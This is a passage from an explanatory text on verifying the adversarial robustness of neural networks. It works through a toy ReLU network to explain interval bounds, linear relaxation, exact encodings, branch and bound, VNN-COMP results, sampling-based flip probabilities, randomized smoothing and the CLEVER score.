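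We solved the toy network by checking which ReLUs were on, and in principle this works for any ReLU network. Once we fix every unit as on or off, the margin is a linear function of the input, and the conditions for that pattern are linear inequalities. Under an ℓ∞ limit, finding the smallest margin for one pattern is then a linear program. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But a large network can have too many patterns to check one by one. Two units have up to four patterns, while 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

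*Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits, such as a margin of zero or less. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if one can also efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) accepted the conclusion but identified and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

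The first half has to show that every network with a counterexample has evidence that is quick to check. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that at least one counterexample can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs, which can be checked by solving a linear program. Their argument also supplies the missing limit on digits. It follows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the weights between them.

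The second half translates an NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and an "or" of three terms becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. The sum of these values is the number of satisfied clauses, so it can equal the total number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. The hard part is ruling out inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, and the original construction got this wrong.

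Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so using shallow networks does not avoid the hardness. This is a worst-case result, so many networks used in practice may still be much easier to verify, and much of the work on verifiers tries to exploit that possibility.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. In the toy network, x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε. After the ReLUs, each unit's output lies between 0 and 2ε. Subtracting the largest possible value of both gives

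m(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

This lower bound on the margin is positive for every ε below 0.25, so interval bounds certify the network for those values. At ε = 0.4 the lower bound is −0.6, so they can't certify the network, even though the real margin never falls below 0.2.

The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. The first unit reaches 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), which require opposite values of x2, but the ranges don't record that both units depend on x2. In a deeper network the bounds get looser with each layer, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Interval bounds are therefore of little use on most ordinary networks. However, they take only about as much computation as running the network twice, and they are popular in certified training, which makes networks easier to prove robust.

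### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps a record of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the number entering a ReLU is z, and we know that it lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Over that range the graph of max(0, z) is flat up to zero and then rises. The straight line joining its two ends, u(z − l)/(u − l), is never below it. In the toy network l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both units, so the line is (z + 2ε)/2. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so replacing them with something at least as large gives a valid lower bound:

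m(x) ≥ 1 − (x1 + x2 + 2ε)/2 − (x1 − x2 + 2ε)/2 = 1 − x1 − 2ε ≥ 1 − 3ε.

The x2 terms now cancel, as they do in the real network when both units are on. The bound is positive for every ε below 1/3, up from 0.25 with intervals. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.2, so it still doesn't prove that the label stays the same.

The remaining error comes from the line overestimating each ReLU's output. At the point (ε, 0), each unit's input is ε and the ReLU's output is also ε, but the line gives 1.5ε. The two excesses of 0.5ε add up to ε, which is the difference between the bound of 1 − 3ε and the true minimum of 1 − 2ε.

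CROWN, a method from 2018, extends this to deep networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing the ReLUs of each layer with lines, until it has a bound that is a linear function of the input. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the minimum of this function is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The lines for a layer depend on l and u for each unit there, which CROWN computes beforehand by applying the same procedure to that unit as if it were the output. If a unit's range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is either on or off throughout the perturbation set and the relaxation loses nothing, so all the looseness comes from units that can be on or off.

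A ReLU that is added to the margin needs a line below its graph instead of above it. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of slope can affect the bound. Suppose the toy network's margin were 1 + max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2), which has a true minimum of 1 − 2ε. A slope of 1 for the first unit gives a bound of 1 − 3ε, but a slope of 0 gives 1 − 2ε, which is exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a refinement called α-CROWN that improves the bounds by gradient ascent. An attacker uses the same kind of search, but a poor search by the verifier may only make it fail to prove something. It can't lead to a false proof, because every valid choice of slopes gives a true lower bound.

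Several other verifiers, including PyRAT and CORA, enclose the possible values in zonotopes, shapes that also record how units depend on shared inputs. On the toy network, a standard zonotope also gives 1 − 3ε.

### Exact encodings

A relaxation replaces the ReLU with something simpler. An exact encoding keeps it and gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver.

One such encoding is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange explain how to express a ReLU in this form. Let z be the number entering the unit and y its output, and add a variable s and a switch t that must be either 0 or 1. The constraints are

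y − s = z, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ u(1 − t), s ≤ −l·t.

If t is 0, then s must be 0, so y = z and the unit is on. If t is 1, then y must be 0, and the unit is off. To search for a counterexample in the toy network, the solver combines these constraints for both units with the limits on x1 and x2 and the condition 1 − y1 − y2 ≤ 0. At ε = 0.4, no values satisfy all the constraints, which proves that the network is robust there. At ε = 0.6, the solver can return the counterexample x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, for which both units output 0.6.

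If the switch can take any value between 0 and 1, this encoding becomes the linear relaxation. For the toy network, the last two constraints are y ≤ 2ε(1 − t) and y − z ≤ 2εt, and adding them gives y ≤ (z + 2ε)/2, the same line as before. At ε = 0.4, the relaxed problem has a solution at (0.4, 0) with both outputs at 0.6 and both switches at 0.25. Its margin is −0.2, but the real network's margin at that input is 0.2, so this apparent counterexample is an artefact of the relaxation.

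Katz and colleagues' Reluplex belongs to another family, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Reluplex adds ReLU constraints to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it proceeds, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary.

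For example, in the relaxed solution at (0.4, 0), both units output 0.6, but their inputs are only 0.4. Moving x2 to −0.2 repairs the second unit by raising its input to 0.6, but it also lowers the first unit's input to 0.2, which makes the mismatch there worse. No series of repairs can succeed, because no counterexample exists at ε = 0.4, but splitting the units is sure to settle the question.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs and five outputs. They reported that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods. Running times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished.

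### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of relaxation with the completeness of an exact method. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not above zero, the verifier picks a unit that could be on or off and computes a new bound for each case. Fixing a unit makes it linear, so the relaxation is exact for that unit. The procedure goes as follows on the toy network at ε = 0.4.

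1. Linear relaxation of the whole square gives a lower bound of −0.2, so the verifier has to split.
2. With the first unit off, the margin is 1 − max(0, x1 − x2). The second unit's output is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2 and this case needs no further work.
3. With the first unit on, the margin is 1 − (x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2). Replacing the remaining ReLU with its line gives 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which falls to −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4). The verifier splits this case again.
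4. With both units on, the margin is 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2.
5. With the first unit on and the second off, the margin is 1 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.2.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are the leaves of the search tree. Every point in the square belongs to at least one of them, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere, which completes the proof. The verifier needed three leaves instead of the four cases we checked by hand because, with the first unit off, it didn't have to split on the second. The bound in each leaf is 1 − 2ε, so the method certifies the network for every ε below the exact flip distance of 0.5. At ε = 0.6, the bound in the leaf with both units on is −0.2, reached at (0.6, 0). The verifier runs the network on that input, the label flips, and the search ends with a counterexample.

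In the worst case, the number of leaves doubles with every undecided unit. Much research goes into tightening the bounds because good bounds close branches early and keep the tree small. Each branch also has a condition, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 when the first unit is off. The toy network's leaves didn't need these conditions, but in larger networks they can improve the bound, and the β-CROWN algorithm includes them in the calculation. Some verifiers also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some of the partly-on solutions violate.

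A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the units. If we cut the toy network's square at ε = 0.4 into eight strips, each 0.1 wide in x2, interval bounds alone prove that the margin is at least 0.1 in every strip. With four strips, they give exactly 0, which is not enough. PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. ACAS Xu has only five inputs to divide, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

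The gaps between the methods depend on the shape of the perturbation set as well as on the network. Under an ℓ2 limit, the number entering each of the toy network's units can reach only √2·ε instead of 2ε, and the same calculations give these results:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin, ℓ∞ | Certifies every ε below | Lower bound on the margin, ℓ2 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
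| Interval bounds | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 | 1 − 2.83ε | 0.354 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | 0.333 | 1 − 2.41ε | 0.414 |
| Branch and bound | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

### From yes-or-no answers to a flip distance

Each of these runs tests a single ε, but we can bound the flip distance by running the verifier repeatedly. A proof at one ε covers every smaller ε, so the flip distance lies between the largest ε with a proof and the distance of the nearest known counterexample. A binary search narrows this gap by repeatedly testing its midpoint.

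For the toy network, we can start with the range from 0 to 0.6. A complete verifier finds proofs at 0.3 and 0.45, then a counterexample at 0.525 and a proof at 0.4875. These four runs place the flip distance between 0.4875 and 0.525, and every further run at least halves that range. Runs close to the flip distance tend to be the slowest, because the smallest margin is barely above or below zero and only a very tight bound can decide the result. At ε = 0.2, interval bounds prove the toy network robust immediately, while at 0.4 even linear relaxation needs two splits.

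An incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound on the flip distance. With linear relaxation alone, the search finds a proof at 0.3 but gets no answer at 0.45, 0.375 or 0.3375, and it gradually closes in on 1/3, which is a valid lower bound. The runs without an answer don't give an upper bound, so that has to come from an attack. Adding a perfect attack would place the flip distance between 1/3 and 0.5.

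### What current verifiers can settle

The best public record of what verifiers can do is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A benchmark's proposer sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. The organizers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A proof or a counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for.

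The leading tool in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounds described above with branch and bound on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it settled 2,575 regular-track instances, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. It won again in July 2026, when it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes per instance.

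These totals can't measure progress from one year to the next, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Nor are they robust accuracies. Some of the properties have nothing to do with flipped labels, such as limits on the error of a network that looks up database entries, and a single benchmark with a very small network supplies almost a third of the 2026 instances. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks in 2026 are more informative:

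| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifier) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (vision transformers, CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
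| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu since Reluplex. Three tools settled all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds each.

The number of parameters turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every instance on VGG16, the largest network in the competition, and failed on more than a third of those on two vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks, because the changes range from all 150,528 input values down to a single pixel, and a single pixel leaves most units fixed. The transformers face a change to every pixel, though only by 1/255. They also multiply together values that all depend on the input, and such products are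 harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Even this benchmark had to use unusually shallow and narrow transformers to be feasible. (A lower-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these instances, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks.)

How hard a property is to prove can depend as much on how the network is written as on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and a property and produces a network that has the same output for every input, but on which the property is harder to prove. It replaces units that are always on or always off with units that can be either. The flip distances don't change, but verifiers take longer, and some fail. In 2026 α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances in the benchmark made this way, while NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, settled 108.

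NP-hardness has been less of an obstacle in the competition than one might expect. The SAT ReLU benchmark builds networks from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, using much the same translation as the hardness proof. Four tools settled all 100 cases within the time limit.

#### How much the branching adds

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, provides a baseline for judging what more compute-intensive methods add. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up without splitting if neither yields a proof. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Ordinary attacks thus account for most of the counterexamples that verifiers find, while most of the proofs seem to require more than a single relaxation.

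The second figure exaggerates the value of branching because several benchmarks exclude easy cases. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple proved none of the rest. The transformer benchmark also leaves out images on which PGD succeeded, which explains why the results there include no counterexamples. The shares in the table therefore describe hard images rather than typical ones. On a malware classifier with no such filtering, SuperSimple found 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 121. On ACAS Xu the figures were 54 and 139. Someone verifying their own network might therefore try the simple method first.

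Progress on the hard images has been uneven. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of instances that α,β-CROWN settled rose from 129 to 160 out of 200 on CIFAR-100, but only from 175 to 177 on TinyImageNet, and it fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers. The images may have differed between the two years, so small changes mean little. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 instances. Strong verifiers had previously taken research groups years to build, so the shortage of usable tools may end sooner than the shortage of computing time.

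#### When time runs out

Verifying a complete test set can take weeks of computing time. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, trained six image classifiers so that their robustness would be easy to prove and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or about 5%, ended without an answer. Those runs alone would take 35 days if done one after another. The competition used 60 instances from these networks, including some of the unfinished ones, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN settled 38, and no other tool settled more.

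Unfinished runs can also distort comparisons between models. Two of the six networks were versions of the same design for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, one wider than the other. The narrower network looks more robust because its certified accuracy was 66.04%, compared with 60.28% for the wider one. But the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one, and any of those images might be robust. The narrower network's robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Only a faster verifier or a more successful attack on the unsettled images could show which is more robust.

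## How likely is a flip, and why is that a different question?

A verifier settles whether any allowed change flips the label. Someone whose camera suffers from dust and electrical noise, and has no enemies, may care more about how often a flip happens. For changes drawn from a stated distribution, Webb and colleagues express this flip probability as an integral, which in terms of the margin m is

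flip probability = ∫ 1[m(x′) ≤ 0] · p(x′) dx′

Here p is the probability density of the changed input x′, and 1[·] equals 1 where the label flips and 0 elsewhere. If p is uniform over the perturbation set, the integral equals the fraction of the set's volume where the label flips.

We can measure that share directly for the toy network, with margin m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2). At ε = 0.5 the share is 0, because the label flips only on an edge of the square, which has no area. At ε = 0.6 the square has sides of 1.2 and an area of 1.44. The label flips everywhere in the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 0.6, which has an area of 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. To the left of the strip, it also flips where x1 + x2 ≥ 1 or x1 − x2 ≥ 1. This adds a right triangle at the top and another at the bottom, each with legs of 0.1 and an area of 0.005. The total flipped area is 0.13, so the share is 0.13/1.44,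 or about 9.0%.

A PGD attack from a random start finds a flip three times out of four at the same ε, so an attacker with two inputs does better than chance, but not overwhelmingly.

### Why likely and possible come apart

The gap becomes enormous when there are many inputs. Take a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 input values, and suppose that a model's margin is a plain sum in which every value has a weight of 1. Each value may change by up to ε, and the margin at the original image is 307.2ε:

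m(x + δ) = 307.2ε + δ1 + δ2 + … + δ3072

An attacker can lower every value by 0.1ε, a tenth of the allowed change. The total change is 3,072 × 0.1ε = 307.2ε, which brings the margin to zero. At ε = 8/255, each value changes by less than one colour step.

If each value changes independently and uniformly at random between −ε and ε, each change has a variance of ε²/3. Variances of independent changes add, so the sum has a variance of 1,024ε² and a standard deviation of 32ε. To flip the label, the sum has to fall 307.2/32 = 9.6 standard deviations below its average. For a sum of independent uniform changes, the chance of falling k or more standard deviations below the average is at most e^(−k²/2), which here is about 10⁻²⁰. At a billion sets of random changes per second, a flip would take more than 3,000 years on average.

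An attacker pushes every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n. With equal weights, the attacker's largest effect is √(3n) times the standard deviation of that random sum. This ratio is about 2.4 for two inputs, 96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

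Real networks are not linear, but the same gap appears in measurements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 on images it had originally classified correctly. Its answers stayed correct 99.30% of the time under uniform noise, but on only 6.33% of the images under a ten-step PGD attack.

The tiny probability in the linear example depends heavily on the values changing independently. Suppose instead that the light varies, so every value in the picture rises or falls by the same random amount between −ε and ε. With the same model and limit, and no attacker, the label flips whenever the picture darkens by at least 0.1ε, which happens 45% of the time.

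### What sampling can establish

The simplest way to estimate a flip probability is to draw n random changes and count the flips. If there are none, we can still put an upper limit on the probability. When the true flip probability is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below about 3/n. For 10,000 draws without a flip, the limit is about 0.03%.

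This reasoning requires no assumptions about how the network works, and the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so it applies to networks far too large to verify. But it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could cause a flip. Ten billion draws without a flip would put the upper limit on the probability of a flip at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the linear model would almost certainly pass that test.

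Measuring a small probability takes more draws than putting a limit on it, because the draws have to include many flips. Getting the error down to around 10% takes about 100 flips, so about 100/p draws. If p is one in a billion, that is 100 billion runs of the network for a single image.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with adaptive multi-level splitting, which builds on a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. The method approaches zero margin in stages, with each stage set so that a fair share of the samples can reach it. For a uniform distribution, the method works as follows.

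1. Draw N changed inputs and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level at the margin that separates the lowest tenth from the rest, or at zero if that margin is already negative.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs at or below the level.
4. Discard the inputs above the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the margin above the level.
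6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the level reaches zero.

The toy network at ε = 0.501 has a flip probability of about 0.1%. The lowest tenth of its margins lie below about 0.18, the lowest tenth of those lie below about 0.018, and about a tenth of those are zero or less. Three stages therefore give the correct probability, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, and no stage has to sample an event rarer than one in ten. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ would take 20 stages. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, that requires about 200 million runs of the network, while direct sampling would need at least 10²⁰.

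If no flip exists, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor, and report an estimate of zero. In one experiment they set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The first test of the method used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, 172 with counterexamples and 328 without. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed the counterexamples for the eight properties where they were rarest. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling. On a larger CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, each estimate took between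 five and fifteen minutes and agreed with direct sampling where flips were common enough to compare.

Another experiment followed an MNIST network through certified training against changes of up to 0.1. Flips became rarer at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 they started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the data. The training method's own verifier ran out of memory at both sizes, so it could not have revealed either trend.

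An estimate of zero is weaker evidence than these results might suggest. The method works well if the moving copies spread through the whole region below each level. If the only flips lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with high margins, every surviving copy may end up outside that pocket, and the procedure will report zero without any indication that it missed them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did not use the technique because it appeared to lack formal guarantees that hold with high probability.

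### Testing a threshold with stated confidence

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* introduced PROVERO, a tool that does give such a guarantee, but for a simpler question. It tests whether the flip probability under uniform changes, which the paper calls adversarial density, is at most a threshold θ. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. If the density is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the density is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least the same probability. It gives no guarantee for densities between θ and θ + η.

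Estimating the density directly would take more than 12·ln(1/δ)/η² draws. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this comes to over 55 million. Most of those draws are unnecessary if the true density is far from the threshold, so PROVERO first runs tests between values that are far apart, which take fewer draws. By the paper's formula, it takes about 150 draws to tell a density of 0 from one of 0.1, and more than seven million to tell 0.1 from 0.101. PROVERO starts with wide gaps and halves them until a test succeeds. If the true density is 0.3 in this example, it needs only 4,246 draws to return "no".

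The paper's experiments covered 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO gave an answer in more than 95% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, a leading verifier of the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and on the MNIST networks it gave no answer for more than half of the inputs at changes above 0.05. But the two tools checked different properties. In the MNIST comparison, PROVERO's "yes" meant that no more than about 0.1% of the allowed changes flip the label, and the linear model would also get a "yes".

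The paper argues that density can nonetheless be used to estimate resistance to attack. For each image, the researchers searched for the largest ε at which PROVERO still certified a density below 0.1%, and compared it with the smallest change that an attack needed. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These averages are impressive for a method that doesn't use the network's internals, but some correlations were weak, such as 0.58 and 0.49 for Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks. Each correlation also covers only 25 images on a single network, so it shows that images which withstand noise tend to withstand attacks on that network, but not that the measure ranks different networks correctly.

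### Noise resistance and attack resistance across models

Zhang and colleagues provide the comparison between networks. They trained 229 models in various ways and measured each one under random noise and under attack. These are their results for three versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the average chance that an image the model originally classified correctly stays correct under uniform noise:

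| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Stays correct, noise up to 0.03 | Stays correct, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The second and third networks differ by half a percentage point at the smaller noise level, but by 46 points under AutoAttack. A low flip probability is therefore very poor evidence that a model can resist an attacker. It is much safer to infer a low flip probability from resistance to an attacker, since every adversarially trained version of this network stayed correct more than 99% of the time at a noise level of 0.03.

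Zhang and colleagues go further and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, because adversarial training already provides this robustness. But their noise figures exclude images that a model misclassifies even without noise, and adversarially trained models misclassify many more of these. Multiplying the columns roughly estimates the share of all noisy images that each model classifies correctly. At 0.03, this is about 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the noise-trained network falls to 66% and the adversarially trained one to 80%, although a fourth network, trained on Gaussian noise, also reaches 80%. Someone who expects only mild random noise would therefore do better with noise training.

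### When nobody knows the distribution

Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely know the right distribution. Camera noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture, for instance, and motion blur depends on how fast the object is moving. They propose to allow a whole family of distributions and report the result for the worst one in the family. They prove that, averaged over inputs,

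worst-case robustness ≤ robustness under the worst distribution in the family ≤ robustness under any one distribution in the family.

If the family contains every possible distribution, the first two are equal, because one of those distributions always gives the most damaging change, which is the one an attacker would choose. For the toy network at ε = 0.6, the flip probability is 9.0% if the change is drawn uniformly, 0 if the draw is restricted to x1 ≤ 0, and 100% if the change is always (0.6, 0).

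Wang and colleagues search for a bad distribution by training a small network to generate noise from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network stayed correct under 99.30% of uniform changes, but under 86.51% of changes drawn from the most damaging noise they learned. At 16/255, the figure fell from 97.26% to 64.88%.

The paper calls these figures conservative, and they are in comparison with uniform noise. But a search for the worst distribution can miss it, just as a search for the worst input can, and this one apparently did. The paper proves that noise that may depend on the image can do at least as much damage as noise that may not. In the experiment at 16/255, however, the network stayed correct 84.17% of the time under noise that depended on the image and only 73.25% under noise that did not depend on it. The search for image-dependent noise evidently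 missed worse distributions, so the true minimum is lower than the reported 84.17%.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also produce a guarantee against every change within a certain distance, provided that one is willing to use a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier and build a smoothed one from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, many times over, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. If the base classifier gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

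R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

The proof uses the overlap between noise clouds around nearby inputs. Moving the picture by a distance d moves its cloud by d, but most of the cloud still covers the same inputs, which limits how far p can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that p falls furthest when the base classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case the new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. They also prove that R is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee.

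Gaussian noise can reveal a nearby flip in the linear model that random sampling of the perturbation set missed. At ε = 8/255, the model's flip distance in ℓ2 terms is about 0.174. Noise with σ = 0.25 changes a typical value by dozens of colour steps, so the label stays the same in only about 76% of draws. The formula turns that share into R = 0.174, which matches the flip distance exactly because smoothing does not change a linear classifier.

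For other models, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the original. For example, a classifier with one input might flip its label only when that input rises by between 0.10 and 0.11, so an attacker can flip it with a change of 0.10. With σ = 0.25, noise lands in that gap only about 1.5% of the time, so p is 98.5% and the certified radius is about 0.545. The smoothed classifier is robust to that distance because most noisy copies of the input still fall outside the gap, but the same certificate would be false for the original.

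#### What the samples cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If that limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. Up to ten in every 10,000 certificates may therefore be false, which a strictly sound verifier would never allow.

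The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, 100 agreeing copies give a radius of about 0.375, and 100,000 give about 0.95, so a thousand times as much computation makes the radius only about two and a half times larger.

Despite this drawback, smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered pictures. At a radius of 2.0, the best certified accuracy was 19%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The radii are small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over all 150,528 values, each value moves by a third of a colour step.

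The base classifier also has to recognize noisy images well, which usually means training it on them. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that noise training also helped when smoothing language models that classify network traffic. Models trained without noise reached certified accuracies of 14% to 57% on two datasets, while those trained with noise reached 68% to 100%. Running these models takes a lot of compute, so Li used only 200 samples per input. By the formula above, that limits the radius to about 0.46 for σ = 0.25.

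Other researchers are trying to avoid the sampling. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) place a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network and calculate its certified radius with a formula. Their method needs a limit on how fast the pretrained network's output can change, and works best when that output forms roughly Gaussian clusters, one per class.

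### The CLEVER score

Sampling can also estimate the flip distance itself. If the margin at the original input is m and falls no faster than a rate L anywhere within reach, then no change smaller than m/L can flip the label. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the rate at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the linear model, this sum is 3,072 everywhere, so the bound is 307.2ε/3,072 = 0.1ε, which is exactly the flip distance. For the toy network, the largest rate is 2, and the bound of 1/2 is also exact.

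For a real network, the largest rate in a region is very hard to compute. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating it by computing gradients at many random points near the input and recording the steepest in each batch. They then extrapolate from these to the largest possible value using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

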